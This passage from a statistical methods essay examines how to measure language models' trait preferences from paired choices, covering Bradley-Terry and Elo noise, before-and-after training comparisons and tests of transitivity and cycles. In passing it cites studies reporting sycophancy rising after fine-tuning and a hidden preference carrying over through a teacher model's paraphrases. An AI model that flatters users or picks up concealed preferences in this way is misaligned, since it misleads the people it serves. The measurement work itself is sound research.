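| Bradley-Terry, 142 | 41 | 81 | 147 | 108 |
| Bradley-Terry, 28 | 93 | 182 | 331 | 244 |
| One pass of Elo updates at K = 32, 142 or 347 | 75 | 147 | 268 | 197 |

The last column matters for charts of the biggest changes. If Maiya and colleagues had tested the same untrained model twice and fitted a Bradley-Terry model each time, a chart of the five largest rises would still have shown bars of roughly 50 to 70 points. With a single pass of Elo updates at K = 32, the bars would have been 140 to 200 points. The real charts are more convincing because their traits make sense for each persona, such as "gentle" for the loving one, and chance wouldn't favor traits that fit. This supports the pattern as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular bar reflects a real change.

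The largest changes are also overestimates, since traits reach the top of such a chart partly by luck. If the true changes follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and the standard error is 26 points, the best guess for one trait is

observed change × τ² / (τ² + 26²)

With τ = 50, an observed rise of 120 points shrinks to about 94. The researcher can estimate τ² by subtracting 26² from the variance of the 144 observed changes.

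Comparing how far two models moved takes four profiles, which raises the standard error to about 37 points. Lambert writes that Qwen was harder to change through character training than Llama or Gemma. A single trait could support a claim like that only if the two models' changes differed by at least 73 points.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Random errors make two profiles look less alike than they are. If the errors in the two runs are independent,

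observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂), with R = T² / (T² + N²)

where T is the standard deviation of a model's true scores and N is that of the noise. R is the reliability of a profile, meaning the correlation to expect between two runs of the test on the same model. The formula applies to ordinary correlations, but rank correlations behave almost identically.

The next table shows the observed correlation for two models whose true profiles correlate at 0.8:

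| Spread of true scores (points) | Noise of 19 points (Bradley-Terry, 347 choices) | Noise of 53 points (Elo, K = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 150 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

In the right-hand column, widening the spread from 50 to 200 points nearly doubles the correlation without any increase in agreement between the models. Character training widened the spread in all three models, so the wider spread could explain part of the rise from 0.44 to 0.87.

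Noise could explain all of it for Elo updates with a large K, but this is very unlikely for a Bradley-Terry fit. With 53 points of noise and a true spread of 200 points after training, the observed scores before training would have needed a standard deviation of only about 73 points for noise to explain everything. With 19 points of noise, they would have needed about 26, which would mean that the original models had hardly any preferences. Running the test twice on each original model would show whether noise is the full explanation, because the correlation between the two runs estimates R directly.

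*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of fine-tuning models to individual users' preferences, includes a check of this sort. It scores answers from 1 to 10 on four traits, and the intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between repeated scores) across independent scoring runs was above 0.88. This makes it easier to trust the trait changes it reports, such as a rise of 0.50 in sycophancy after fine-tuning. But repeating only the scoring tests just the judge, so the repeat run for a trait profile should also generate new answers.

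The replication on the moehlert blog shows why a repeat measurement is needed. The trait rankings from before and after sycophancy training correlated at 0.42 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.70 for the 70-billion one. The author concluded that training had reshuffled the smaller model's preferences and largely preserved the larger model's. But with 28 choices per trait, turning one loss into a win moves a fitted score by about 25 points. ValueArena similarly warns that one lucky win on a small set of scenarios can shift a score by tens of points. If the author used K = 32 and the true scores had a spread of 100 points, two rankings of an unchanged model would correlate at only about 0.68. The 0.70 is therefore compatible with no change, and some of the difference between the two correlations may come from a difference in how widely the models' true scores spread.

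In the same replication, after reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on AI-generated preferences, the 8-billion-parameter model's ranking correlated with the original at only 0.14. This third result is more reliable because the model's scores were also more spread out than any other version's, which should have raised the correlation if the order had stayed the same.

### Nine models of early 2026

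Krishna and colleagues compared all 36 pairs of their nine models. The rank correlations ranged from 0.636, between Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini, to 0.906, between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, with a mean of 0.763. "Structured" ranked first in six models and no lower than ninth in the other three. "Foolish" and "sycophantic" were among the bottom 15 traits in all nine.

The highest of these correlations limits how large the noise can be, since two profiles shouldn't correlate more strongly than √(R₁ × R₂), apart from small chance variations. If the profiles are equally reliable, a correlation of 0.906 requires true scores with a spread of at least 90 points when the noise is 29 points, and about 165 when it is 53. GPT-5.1's average score of 757 on the 17 creative traits also means that the standard deviation of its scores is at least 89 points, whatever its scores on the other traits. The 150-point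 spread assumed in the earlier examples is therefore realistic for these two models.

According to Krishna and colleagues, the scores of Ministral and Grok 4 Fast are more concentrated around 1,000, which makes their profiles less reliable and lowers their correlations with every other model. A low correlation for such a model may reflect weak preferences as much as preferences that differ from the other model's.

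Krishna and colleagues also report that models with more concentrated scores are more creative, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions, because a model that scores creative traits far below 1,000 must have a wide spread of scores.

**Disagreement in the middle ranks.** The models agree about the top and bottom of the list and disagree in between, a pattern Krishna and colleagues call an inverted U. Sampling noise explains part of this pattern.

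Even without any noise, the conversion from scores to ranks would produce most of the inverted U. A mean correlation of 0.763 among 144 traits means that a trait's rank varies by about 20 places across the models. Suppose that the scores form a bell curve and that the models differ by the same typical amount on every trait. Because traits crowd together in the middle, that amount moves a trait more places there than at the ends. A rough calculation gives these standard deviations:

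| Average rank of the trait | Reported variation (places) | Expected if models differ equally on every trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | 12 |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | 23 |
| 101–144 | 15.7 | 16 |

The match is close except at the very top, where the models agree somewhat more than expected. Krishna and colleagues read the difference between 9.2 and 15.7 as evidence that training amplifies traits better than it suppresses them. But the bottom group has 44 traits and reaches much further into the crowded middle than the top group of 20. This mismatch accounts for more than half of the difference.

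Some traits varied much more than the average for their group, such as "poetic" (36.8 places), "contemplative" (34.9) and "playful" (31.1). With only nine models, each figure is uncertain. If the models differed equally on every trait, the most variable of 50 middle traits would still reach about 37 places by chance.

The models may still differ in character. The calculation assumes that they do, but that the differences are no larger for middle-ranked traits. Better evidence for distinct characters comes from a principal component analysis, which identifies groups of traits that vary together from model to model. The component on the horizontal axis of Krishna and colleagues' plot accounts for 32.4% of the variation among the models, whereas independent noise in nine profiles would put less than a fifth of the variation into any one component. So some models do score higher on a whole group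 of traits, and Krishna and colleagues describe the models that deviate from the norm as more poetic and humorous.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

The profiles of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 correlate at 0.831. Krishna and colleagues think it highly likely that the two models share a base model. If so, the differences between their profiles come from later training. GPT-5.1's profile is closer to Claude Haiku 4.5's, a competitor's model, than to GPT-4o's, although a narrower spread in GPT-4o's scores could produce the same result.

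Krishna and colleagues describe the newer model as more professional and less expressive. "Conservative" rose 61 places, while "idealistic" fell 62, "nostalgic" 52 and "enthusiastic" 47. They note that the changes match OpenAI's evaluations, in which the share of sycophantic responses fell from 14.5% to under 6%.

Places are a poor unit for comparing such shifts. The table converts four of them to approximate points, assuming that both models' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 150 points:

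| Trait | Rank in GPT-4o | Rank in GPT-5.1 | Change in places | Approximate change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poetic | 29 | 124 | −95 | −290 |
| patient | 79 | 17 | +62 | +200 |
| structured | 9 | 1 | +8 | +160 |
| mystical | 111 | 136 | −25 | −120 |

"Structured" moved only eight places, but by this estimate its score changed more than that of "mystical", which moved 25. With 142 choices per trait and a Bradley-Terry fit, the threshold for a change in a trait picked out of the whole list is 147 points. "Poetic" and "patient" pass it comfortably, but "structured" does so only narrowly, and scores at the top of the list have larger errors. If the scores came from a single pass of Elo updates at K = 32, the threshold is 268 points and only "poetic" passes. Krishna and colleagues have published all their data, so anyone can refit the scores and calculate proper intervals.

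### Deciding whether training moved a trait

A before-and-after test can avoid most of these problems if the researcher plans both runs together:

1. Fix the trait list, the prompt, the judge and the scoring method. Write down the few traits that training should move, and in which direction.
2. Draw the trials once, each with its two traits, their order and a user message. Give exactly the same trials to the original and the trained model.
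3. Run the original model a second time on the same trials. Its two profiles show how much the scores change when nothing has happened to the model.
4. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to each run, with the same prior and an average of 1,000, and subtract the scores.
5. Bootstrap by message, as for a single profile, but keep the trials from the original and the trained model together and recalculate the changes in each resample. The standard deviation of a trait's resampled changes is its standard error.
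6. In each resample, find how far every trait's change lies from the original estimate, in standard errors, and save the largest distance. The value that 95% of these distances stay below is the critical value, which will be near 3.6 for 144 traits.
7. Count a trait as moved if its change, plus or minus the critical value times its standard error, excludes zero. For the traits named in advance, find a separate critical value using only those traits.

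Matching the trials removes variation unrelated to training. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tests whether models pick up a preference from another model's paraphrases. It matches trials by putting the same 50 questions to every model, sampling 200 answers to each, and comparing the results question by question. Models trained on paraphrases from a teacher told to love dolphins showed a preference for dolphins 19.1 percentage points stronger than models with a neutral teacher.

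Matching improves precision more when the two models respond more similarly to the same trial. If the results of matched trials have a correlation of r, matching multiplies the standard error of a change by √(1 − r). At r = 0.3, the standard error falls from 26 points to 22. If training has changed the model so much that r is near zero, matching adds little precision, but it still ensures that both models faced the same opponents and messages.

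The messages also need to match because trained traits can show more in some settings than in others. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that trained traits show less when a model works as an agent that sends emails. In a follow-up test, most of the gap came from the agent set-up and some from the email format. If the first run used chat messages and the second used agent tasks, successful training could look like a failure. A change measured on chat messages also may not carry over to other work.

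Suppose that in a test of the loving persona, each change has a standard error of 22 points. "Gentle" rises by 120 points and "patient" by 60. With the critical value for the whole list, the interval for "gentle" runs from 41 to 199 points, so it moved. The interval for "patient" runs from −19 to 139, so the researcher can't tell whether it moved. If the researcher had named "patient" in advance as one of five target traits, the critical value would be about 2.6 and the interval would run from 3 to 117, barely enough to count as a change.

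Such an interval applies to one trained model. Training again with a different random seed would produce a slightly different model, and collecting more trait choices from one model doesn't measure that difference. Showing that the training method itself makes models more patient therefore requires several training runs and a standard error that includes the variation between them.

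## Testing whether the choices fit a single ranking

Comparing two profiles score by score makes sense only if the scores describe each language model's choices well, which a Bradley-Terry fit doesn't guarantee.

### What a single ranking requires

Suppose a language model chooses "precise" over "warm" 60% of the time and "warm" over "playful" 70% of the time. The conditions these three traits meet then depend on how often the model chooses "precise" over "playful":

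| "Precise" over "playful" | Strictest condition met |
|---|---|
| 77.8% | Bradley-Terry: the log-odds add up exactly |
| Any other rate of 70% or more | Strong stochastic transitivity: at least the larger of the other two rates |
| 60% to 70% | Moderate stochastic transitivity: at least the smaller of the two |
| 50% to 60% | Weak stochastic transitivity: at least half |
| Below 50% | None, because the traits form a cycle |

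*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes weak stochastic transitivity as the least demanding condition that guarantees an overall order, possibly with ties. A researcher who only wants to list the traits from most to least preferred needs nothing stricter. Trait scores require the stricter Bradley-Terry condition, because the gap between two scores is meant to give a win probability.

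The condition has a simple form for any three traits A, B and C. If P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B, then

P(AB) × P(BC) × P(CA) = P(BA) × P(CB) × P(AC)

The left side is the chance that single choices on the three pairs form a cycle in one direction, and the right side is the chance of a cycle in the other direction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two sides are equal because both have the product of the three strengths as the numerator and the same denominator. With rates of 60%, 70% and 77.8%, both sides equal 9.3%.

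The condition means that A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A add up to zero. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) notes that if this holds for every set of three items, one list of scores reproduces all the leads. Longer cycles therefore need no separate check.

### Why a raw count of cycles misleads

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting the cycles among sets of three, which they called circular triads. Suppose a language model compares every pair of n traits once, and trait i wins wᵢ times. In any three traits that don't form a circular triad, exactly one trait beats both of the others. A trait with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 sets, so the number of circular triads is

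d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

Their coefficient of consistence compares d with the largest number possible:

ζ = 1 − d/d_max

where d_max is (n³ − n)/24 for an odd number of traits and (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even number. For example, if five traits have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, they contain 10 − 8 = 2 circular triads out of a possible 5, and ζ is 0.6. A value of 1 means no circular triads.

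The coefficient is easy to misread when the choices are partly random. Suppose a language model chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 69%. These preferences are transitive and fit the Bradley-Terry model. But if the researcher records only one choice per pair, the three results form a cycle 22% of the time. Coin tosses would form a cycle 25% of the time. Even with eleven choices per pair, the majorities would form a cycle about 10% of the time.

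If 144 traits fit the Bradley-Terry model and their scores have a standard deviation of 150 points, a single round robin will still contain roughly 81,000 circular triads, about 17% of all sets of three. The coefficient of consistence would be about 0.35, which could be mistaken for evidence of confused preferences even though the language model has one consistent ranking.

With one choice per pair, the number of cyclic triads can't be used to detect a poor fit to a Bradley-Terry model. It depends only on how many times each trait wins, and a fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces those totals whatever the pattern of choices. Okahara and colleagues also object, more generally, that the number of cyclic triads need not rise as preferences move further from transitivity.

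In *Close and Sort*, a study of language models as judges, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) built 3,600 small tables of results, each comparing seven AI systems of similar quality on five questions. In 1,249 of the tables (35%), the majority results contained at least one cycle. But seven systems form 35 sets of three. If the three systems in a set were equally good and their scores varied at random from question to question, majorities over five questions would form a cycle about 7% of the time. Many of the observed cycles could therefore be due to chance in a small sample.

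A low count of cycles is easier to interpret. In his study of GPT-5.1's preferences among teaching scenarios, Autenrieth sampled 10,000 sets of three scenarios and found cycles in only 22, or 0.22%. He compares this with the 25% expected from random answers. With ten answers per pair, the rate expected from random answers is closer to 11% if ties don't count as preferences, because ten random answers split evenly about a quarter of the time. The observed rate is far below either figure.

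GPT-5.1 also gave the same answer all ten times for 74% of the pairs, which left few pairs close enough to form a cycle by chance. This is good evidence that its stated preferences among those scenarios follow an order. It is weaker evidence about trait choices, which also depend on a judge.

### Simulating choices from the fitted model

The right benchmark for a count, or for any other measure of misfit, is the value it would have if the Bradley-Terry model were true. Simulation provides this:

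1. Fit the scores, including a term for the order in which the prompt lists the traits.
2. For each pair, simulate as many choices as the real data contain, using the fitted win probabilities.
3. Refit the scores to the simulated choices and calculate the measure of misfit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the simulated values are as large as the real one, the model fits poorly.

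When every pair has many choices, a good measure is the sum over pairs of

(actual wins − expected wins)² / (n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of choices for the pair and p is the fitted win probability. For 20 traits with 68 choices per pair, the sum should be about 171 if the model is right: 190 pairs minus the 19 independent gaps that the fit adjusts. A total much above 200 would be suspicious.

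This measure fails when each pair has only one choice. If the fitted probability is 50%, the squared deviation is 0.25 whichever trait wins, so it gives no information about the fit. With two separate choices on the same pair, we can subtract the fitted probability from each result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and multiply the two deviations. These products average about zero if the fitted probability is right, and 0.1², or 0.01, if the true rate is 10 percentage points away from it.

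A single product gives almost no evidence of misfit, but 144 traits have 10,296 pairs. By a rough calculation, two choices per pair give an 80% chance of detecting misfit when the true rates typically differ from the fitted ones by about 7 percentage points. The simulation in the steps above also corrects for a small bias caused by fitting the scores to the same choices. The test can show that a single set of scores is inadequate, but it can't identify the traits responsible.

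Grouping the traits helps with that. The researcher has to sort them into groups, such as creative, warm and businesslike, before looking at the results. If 17 creative traits are each compared once with 20 warm ones, the overall win rate across those 340 choices has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Comparing this rate with the ranking model's prediction can show, for example, that creative traits beat warm ones more often than expected.

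*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether paired comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model, also called the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

### Predicting pairs the model has not seen

Another check is to hide all the choices for a fifth of the pairs, fit the scores to the rest, and predict the win rates for the hidden pairs. Hiding individual choices at random would be a weaker test, because other choices from the same pair would still be used for fitting.

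The predictions won't match the recorded win rates perfectly even when the model is right. With 68 choices between two equally preferred traits, the recorded win rate typically differs from the true one by about 6 percentage points, an average squared error of 0.0037. If the total error were 0.0062, the remaining 0.0025 would mean that the predictions are typically wrong by 5 percentage points. Errors in the fitted scores alone could make them wrong by about 2 points, which would explain only about 0.0004 of that 0.0025, so most of it would point to a poor fit.

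Comparing the single ranking with a rival model is more informative. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) divided the pairs into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. They compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with one that allowed for random guessing, and with a mixture of up to five orderings. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as the simpler models, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and the half-lives of radioactive atoms. Random errors on some pairs wouldn't help predict others, so these gains suggest a systematic pattern that a single ranking misses.

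Some accuracy measures overstate how well a model fits the choices. Autenrieth reports that a fitted model correctly predicted which scenario GPT-5.1 preferred in 92.79% of pairs, but he tested it on the same pairs he used to fit it. The figure also measures only the direction of each preference. A model could predict every direction correctly and still give the wrong win rates, as in the earlier example of three pairs with equal 70% majorities.

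### Splitting the leads into a ranking and a cyclic part

A researcher may also want to measure how far the choices depart from a single ranking. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) offers a way to do this called a Hodge decomposition, which splits a table of leads into a part that fits a single list of scores and a part that runs in cycles.

Suppose a language model chooses "precise" over "warm" 74% of the time, "warm" over "playful" 74% and "precise" over "playful" 67%. In Elo points, the leads are about 180, 180 and 120. In a complete table, each trait's score is the average of its leads over all the traits, counting its lead over itself as zero. This gives 100 for "precise", 0 for "warm" and −100 for "playful". Subtracting the gaps between these scores from the actual leads gives the cyclic part:

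| Pair | Actual lead | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| precise over warm | 180 | 100 | +80 |
| warm over playful | 180 | 100 | +80 |
| precise over playful | 120 | 200 | −80 |

The cyclic part is a push of 80 points from "precise" to "warm", from "warm" to "playful" and from "playful" back to "precise". It accounts for 24% of the sum of squared leads. The cyclic part adds nothing to any trait's average lead, so the two parts don't overlap.

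Singh and Davidov give an example with the same structure that shows why a cyclic part need not produce a cycle. Neighbouring traits are 100 points apart in the ranking part. Strong stochastic transitivity fails once the cyclic push exceeds 50 points, but the order remains valid until the push reaches 200, beyond which "precise" loses its majority over "playful".

If some pairs of traits are never compared, the decomposition may also contain a harmonic part, a circular pattern that runs through four or more traits but doesn't show up among any three that were all compared with each other. It can't occur when every pair is compared.

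Okahara and colleagues warn that a Bradley-Terry fit to wins and losses doesn't cleanly separate the ranking from the cyclic part. Because the fit matches win totals and converts score leads to win probabilities along a curve, a cyclic pattern can distort the fitted scores. The distortion is slight in the example, where neighbouring traits are about 101 points apart in a Bradley-Terry fit and 100 in the decomposition, but larger cyclic parts can distort the scores more.

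Sampling noise also makes the leads look cyclic. A ranking of 144 traits has only 143 independent gaps, which leaves 10,153 independent ways for the leads to be cyclic, so almost all the noise ends up in the cyclic part. Even with 20 traits and 68 choices per pair, a perfectly consistent language model would have a cyclic share of about 5%, assuming its scores have a standard deviation of 150 points. With one choice per pair, every lead would be infinite, and the share couldn't be calculated without a prior.

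In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) base a formal test on the size of the cyclic part. In their simulations, this test detected cyclic patterns much more often than one based on Kendall and Babington Smith's count. They also prove that such a test has no power when the compared pairs contain no closed loop, as when each trait is compared only with its neighbours on a list. A trait-choice test can therefore detect a cycle among three traits only if it includes all three pairs.

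Their main method assumes continuous measurements, such as the margin of victory in a basketball game. Trait choices record only the winner, so the researcher should use simulated choices to set the threshold instead of taking it from the continuous version.

### Comparing transitive and unrestricted models

The tests so far check whether the data would be surprising if a single ranking were right. A Bayes factor instead measures how strongly the data favour one model over another. It is the probability of the data under the first model divided by their probability under the second, each averaged over the win probabilities its model allows.

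To test a condition such as weak stochastic transitivity, the researcher starts with a range of possible win probabilities and calculates the share of that range that meets the condition. The researcher then recalculates the share after taking the data into account. The Bayes factor in favour of the condition is the second share divided by the first.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied this to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. These models are several generations old, but the design would work for newer ones. The models chose between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of winning $4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, taken from earlier experiments on people, and the prompts displayed the chances and prizes in six formats. Each model was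 given each pair in both orders with ten random seeds, which produced 20 choices per pair in each format and 60,000 choices across all ten models.

Song and colleagues compared an unrestricted model with weak stochastic transitivity and with a mixture of orderings, in which one of several rankings governs any given choice. With up to five gambles, a mixture requires that

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

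for every three of them. Rates of 90%, 90% and 60% satisfy weak transitivity but break this rule, since they add up to 1.2.

They calculated 600 Bayes factors and treated a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity. Only 11 were below it, ten for the mixture and one for weak transitivity. All 11 came from versions fine-tuned for chat or instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six involved percentages combined with dollar signs, so the wording of the prompt may have contributed to the violations.

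This is evidence that clear violations were rare, but it is weaker evidence of orderly preferences. Suppose a model always picks whichever gamble is labelled Gamble 1, regardless of the prizes. Because Song and colleagues combined the two orders, each gamble in a pair would win 10 of its 20 choices. The Bayes factor for weak transitivity would be about 1, which is inconclusive. The Bayes factor for the mixture would be close to its maximum of 20, because the mixture allows only about 5% of the possible tables of win probabilities for five gambles, and a table of even splits lies well inside that region.

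The mixture was consistently the preferred model for the base versions of Llama, which have no chat or instruction tuning. A tendency to choose whichever option is in one position could produce that result, even without any preference among the gambles. Separate results for each order of the options would show whether it did.

Okahara and colleagues propose a different Bayesian method that estimates the ranking and cyclic parts together. It gives a probability for each level of transitivity, so researchers don't need a separate test for each condition.

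### A test of strong transitivity in seven open models

In one of the most extensive tests on language models, Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B, to choose between items in four tasks. Two tasks were factual, asking which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which person should be sacrificed in a runaway-car dilemma. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs, and the models judged each pair repeatedly under four prompts and in both orders.

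The test measures how far the choices break strong stochastic transitivity. It first sorts the items by their average win rate, known as the Borda count. For every three items i, j and k in that order, it calculates

deficit = max(0, max(P(ij), P(jk)) − P(ik))

and then averages over all sets of three. If i beats j 60% of the time and j beats k 70%, then i should beat k at least 70% of the time. A rate of 65% gives a deficit of 0.05.

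Sampling noise produces some deficit even when strong transitivity holds, so the test needs a null model to estimate how much to expect. Chawla and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their Borda counts and never falls as that difference grows. They fit the probability curve to the data without assuming a particular shape, such as the Bradley-Terry model's. They then simulate 1,000 sets of choices from the fitted curve and compare the simulated deficits with the observed one.

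The real deficit was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Combining prompts could create such patterns if each prompt led to a different ranking. To rule this out, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. For each of the 27 pairings of model and task that they list, the deficit exceeded the simulated average in all eight tests, and the result was significant at the 5% level every time. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas, with a median of about 0.03, so some of the significant departures were tiny.

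### What the rejection shows

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single preference utility, "however noisy", can explain the results. This conclusion is broader than what they tested. They define random utility models as those in which each item has a fixed score, the same kind of noise is added to every score, and the language model picks the item whose noisy score is higher at that moment. All random utility models of this kind satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

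Thurstone's model with a separate variance for each item allows A to usually beat B, and B to usually beat C, while A beats C less often than B does. In the earlier example, the appeal of "poetic" varies much more than that of "warm" or "formal". If the average appeal of "poetic" rises from 1 to 1.5, the language model chooses "poetic" over "warm" 63% of the time, "warm" over "formal" 76%, and "poetic" over "formal" only 69%. The deficit is 7 percentage points (76 minus 69), but every majority agrees with the ranking by average appeal.

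This gap matters because Autenrieth, following Mazeika and colleagues, fitted this version of Thurstone's model. Chawla and colleagues cite Mazeika and colleagues as an example of the approach they reject, but the null model Chawla and colleagues use excludes unequal variances. Economists often use "random utility model" more broadly, for any model in which the person or system draws a set of utilities at random before choosing. In that sense, the mixture that Chawla and colleagues prefer is also a random utility model.

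Unequal variances alone can't produce a cycle, so they don't explain the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, if it is real. But that cycle was found by searching 19,600 sets of three, so it needs to be confirmed on new choices. The overall deficit doesn't show how many such cycles exist. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a mixture of orderings from noise that is correlated between items.

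The null model also uses differences in Borda counts to approximate differences in scores. This works well when the scores are close together, but with a wider spread it can fail even if the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. For example, in a large set of items whose scores have a standard deviation of 300 points, two items 100 points apart in the middle of the list differ by about 9 percentage points in average win rate. Two items equally far apart near the top differ by only about 3 percentage points, because both win almost every choice. The null model would give these two pairs different win probabilities, although the true probabilities are the same. Running the test on choices simulated from a known Bradley-Terry model would show how often it wrongly rejects a single ranking.

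The labels could also create false patterns. In the procedure that Chawla and colleagues describe, each pair gets two random letters as labels and keeps them for all its repeats. If a language model favours some letters over others, this shifts each pair's result in a direction unrelated to the items. With the order held fixed, repeats don't average the shift out. A shift of 50 Elo points would turn an even choice into a 57% majority. Drawing new letters for every repeat would prevent the problem.

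In a trait-choice test, reusing one user message for all the repeats of a pair would have an effect similar to that of random letters. Testing every pair with every message, or drawing a new message for each trial, avoids this.

### Testing the existing trait data

No one seems to have published a test of whether trait choices fit a single ranking, and the evidence from other tasks doesn't settle the question. Autenrieth found very few majority cycles in GPT-5.1's stated preferences, while Chawla and colleagues found widespread violations of strong transitivity in smaller open models. These results are compatible because a language model's choices can violate strong transitivity without forming any cycles.

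The existing trait data could be used for a first test, because some pairs came up several times. Multiplying the deviations of repeated choices in Krishna and colleagues' data would give about 5,100 products per model, enough for an 80% chance of detecting misfit if the fitted win probabilities are typically wrong by about 8 percentage points. The 25,000 choices that Maiya and colleagues collected for each wording would give about 30,000 products, enough to detect errors of 5 or 6 points.

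A significant result would still need interpretation, because the judge's mistakes can also break the Bradley-Terry condition. In the earlier example, a 10% error rate moved one recorded win rate 2.5 percentage points away from the Bradley-Terry prediction. Neither dataset can reliably detect a departure that small, so such evenly spread errors probably would not explain a clear rejection. Uneven errors, such as a judge confusing only certain pairs of traits, could have a larger effect. Human labels on the pairs with the worst fit would help to identify these errors.

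## Why trait choices form cycles

A cycle that reappears in new choices shows that no single ranking fits, but not why. Chawla and colleagues list three explanations from research on choice, which are comparing options on several dimensions, random influences that affect similar options together, and pooling choices that follow different orderings. In a trait-choice test, the order in which the options are presented and the judge's mistakes could also cause cycles. These causes produce different patterns, so follow-up experiments can tell most of them apart.

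### Artefacts tied to particular pairs

A language model with no trait preferences can still produce a cycle if it favours Choice 1 or Choice 2 in the prompt written by Maiya and colleagues and each pair always appears in the same order. Random ordering only partly protects against this when a pair comes up once or twice, since two trials share the same order half the time.

Presenting every pair equally often in both orders solves the problem. If the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of Choice 1 in both orders, it favours the other trait when the two swap places, so averaging over the orders can shrink a majority but never reverse it. A researcher who suspects that a cycle is a position artefact can therefore repeat its three pairs in both orders and check whether the cycle remains in the average.

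The judge can create a cycle by making mistakes in one pair. Suppose a language model chooses "precise" over "calm" 55% of the time, "calm" over "playful" 55%, and "precise" over "playful" 60%. If the judge labels a quarter of the precise answers in the last pair as playful, the recorded rate for "precise" falls to 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%, and the three traits form a cycle.

A judge's mistakes can reverse a preference only when the mistakes are one-sided and the preference is weak. The judge must misread more than 17% of the winning trait's answers to reverse a 60% preference, and more than 33% to reverse a 75% preference.

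The simplest check is to have people, or a judge model from another family, label the same answers again. If the cycle disappears, the judge caused it. The researcher can also measure the judge's errors by telling the language model which trait to adopt and comparing the judge's labels with the assigned traits. With 100 answers for each of the three traits, each judged in both of its pairs, this takes 600 verdicts. The measured error rates may be too low, because a model told to be playful may be more obviously playful than one that chose the trait freely.

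A model by Okahara and colleagues can use such measurements as known attributes of each pair. It divides whatever the attributes don't explain into a ranking part and a cyclic part. Each attribute must change sign when the two traits are swapped. For example, an attribute could be the rate at which the judge mistakes precise answers for playful ones, minus the rate of the opposite mistake. Differences between attributes of single traits, such as how common each word is, can't explain a cycle because they add up along a chain, as score differences do. Okahara and colleagues applied their model to two datasets on dominance among animals.

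### Different rankings in different contexts

A language model may also rank the traits differently for different kinds of message. Suppose that a third of the messages ask for help with code, a third come from people in distress, and a third ask for fiction. The model always follows these rankings:

- **Coding:** precise, calm, playful
- **Distress:** calm, playful, precise
- **Fiction:** playful, precise, calm

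Each ranking is sensible and consistent, but the pooled choices form a cycle:

| Kind of message | Precise or calm? | Calm or playful? | Playful or precise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | precise | calm | precise |
| Distress | calm | calm | playful |
| Fiction | precise | playful | playful |
| All messages | precise, 2 to 1 | calm, 2 to 1 | playful, 2 to 1 |

As with any evenly balanced cycle, a Bradley-Terry fit would give all three traits a score of 1,000.

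This is the paradox of voting, with kinds of message in place of voters. Chawla and colleagues trace the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785 by showing that a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority vote even though every voter has a consistent ranking. Kenneth May extended the argument to probabilistic choices in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954).

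The cycle depends on the mix of messages. "Precise" beats "calm" except in distress, "calm" beats "playful" except in fiction, and "playful" beats "precise" except in coding. All three majorities hold only while distress, fiction and coding each make up less than half of the messages. If coding rises to 60% and the other two fall to 20% each, "precise" beats "calm" 80% of the time, "calm" beats "playful" 80%, and "precise" beats "playful" 60%. The cycle disappears, and the pooled order is the same as the order within coding messages. But the choices still violate strong stochastic transitivity, because 60% is less than 80%.

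Pooling also limits how strong a cycle can be. Song and colleagues tested a rule for mixtures of orderings, which implies that the three win rates around a cycle can't average more than 2/3, or about 67%. The example reaches that limit exactly. If every pair was tested with the same mix of messages, a cycle in which each trait beats the next 80% of the time would need another cause. With 100 choices per pair, the recorded rates would have to average about 71% to be clearly above the limit.

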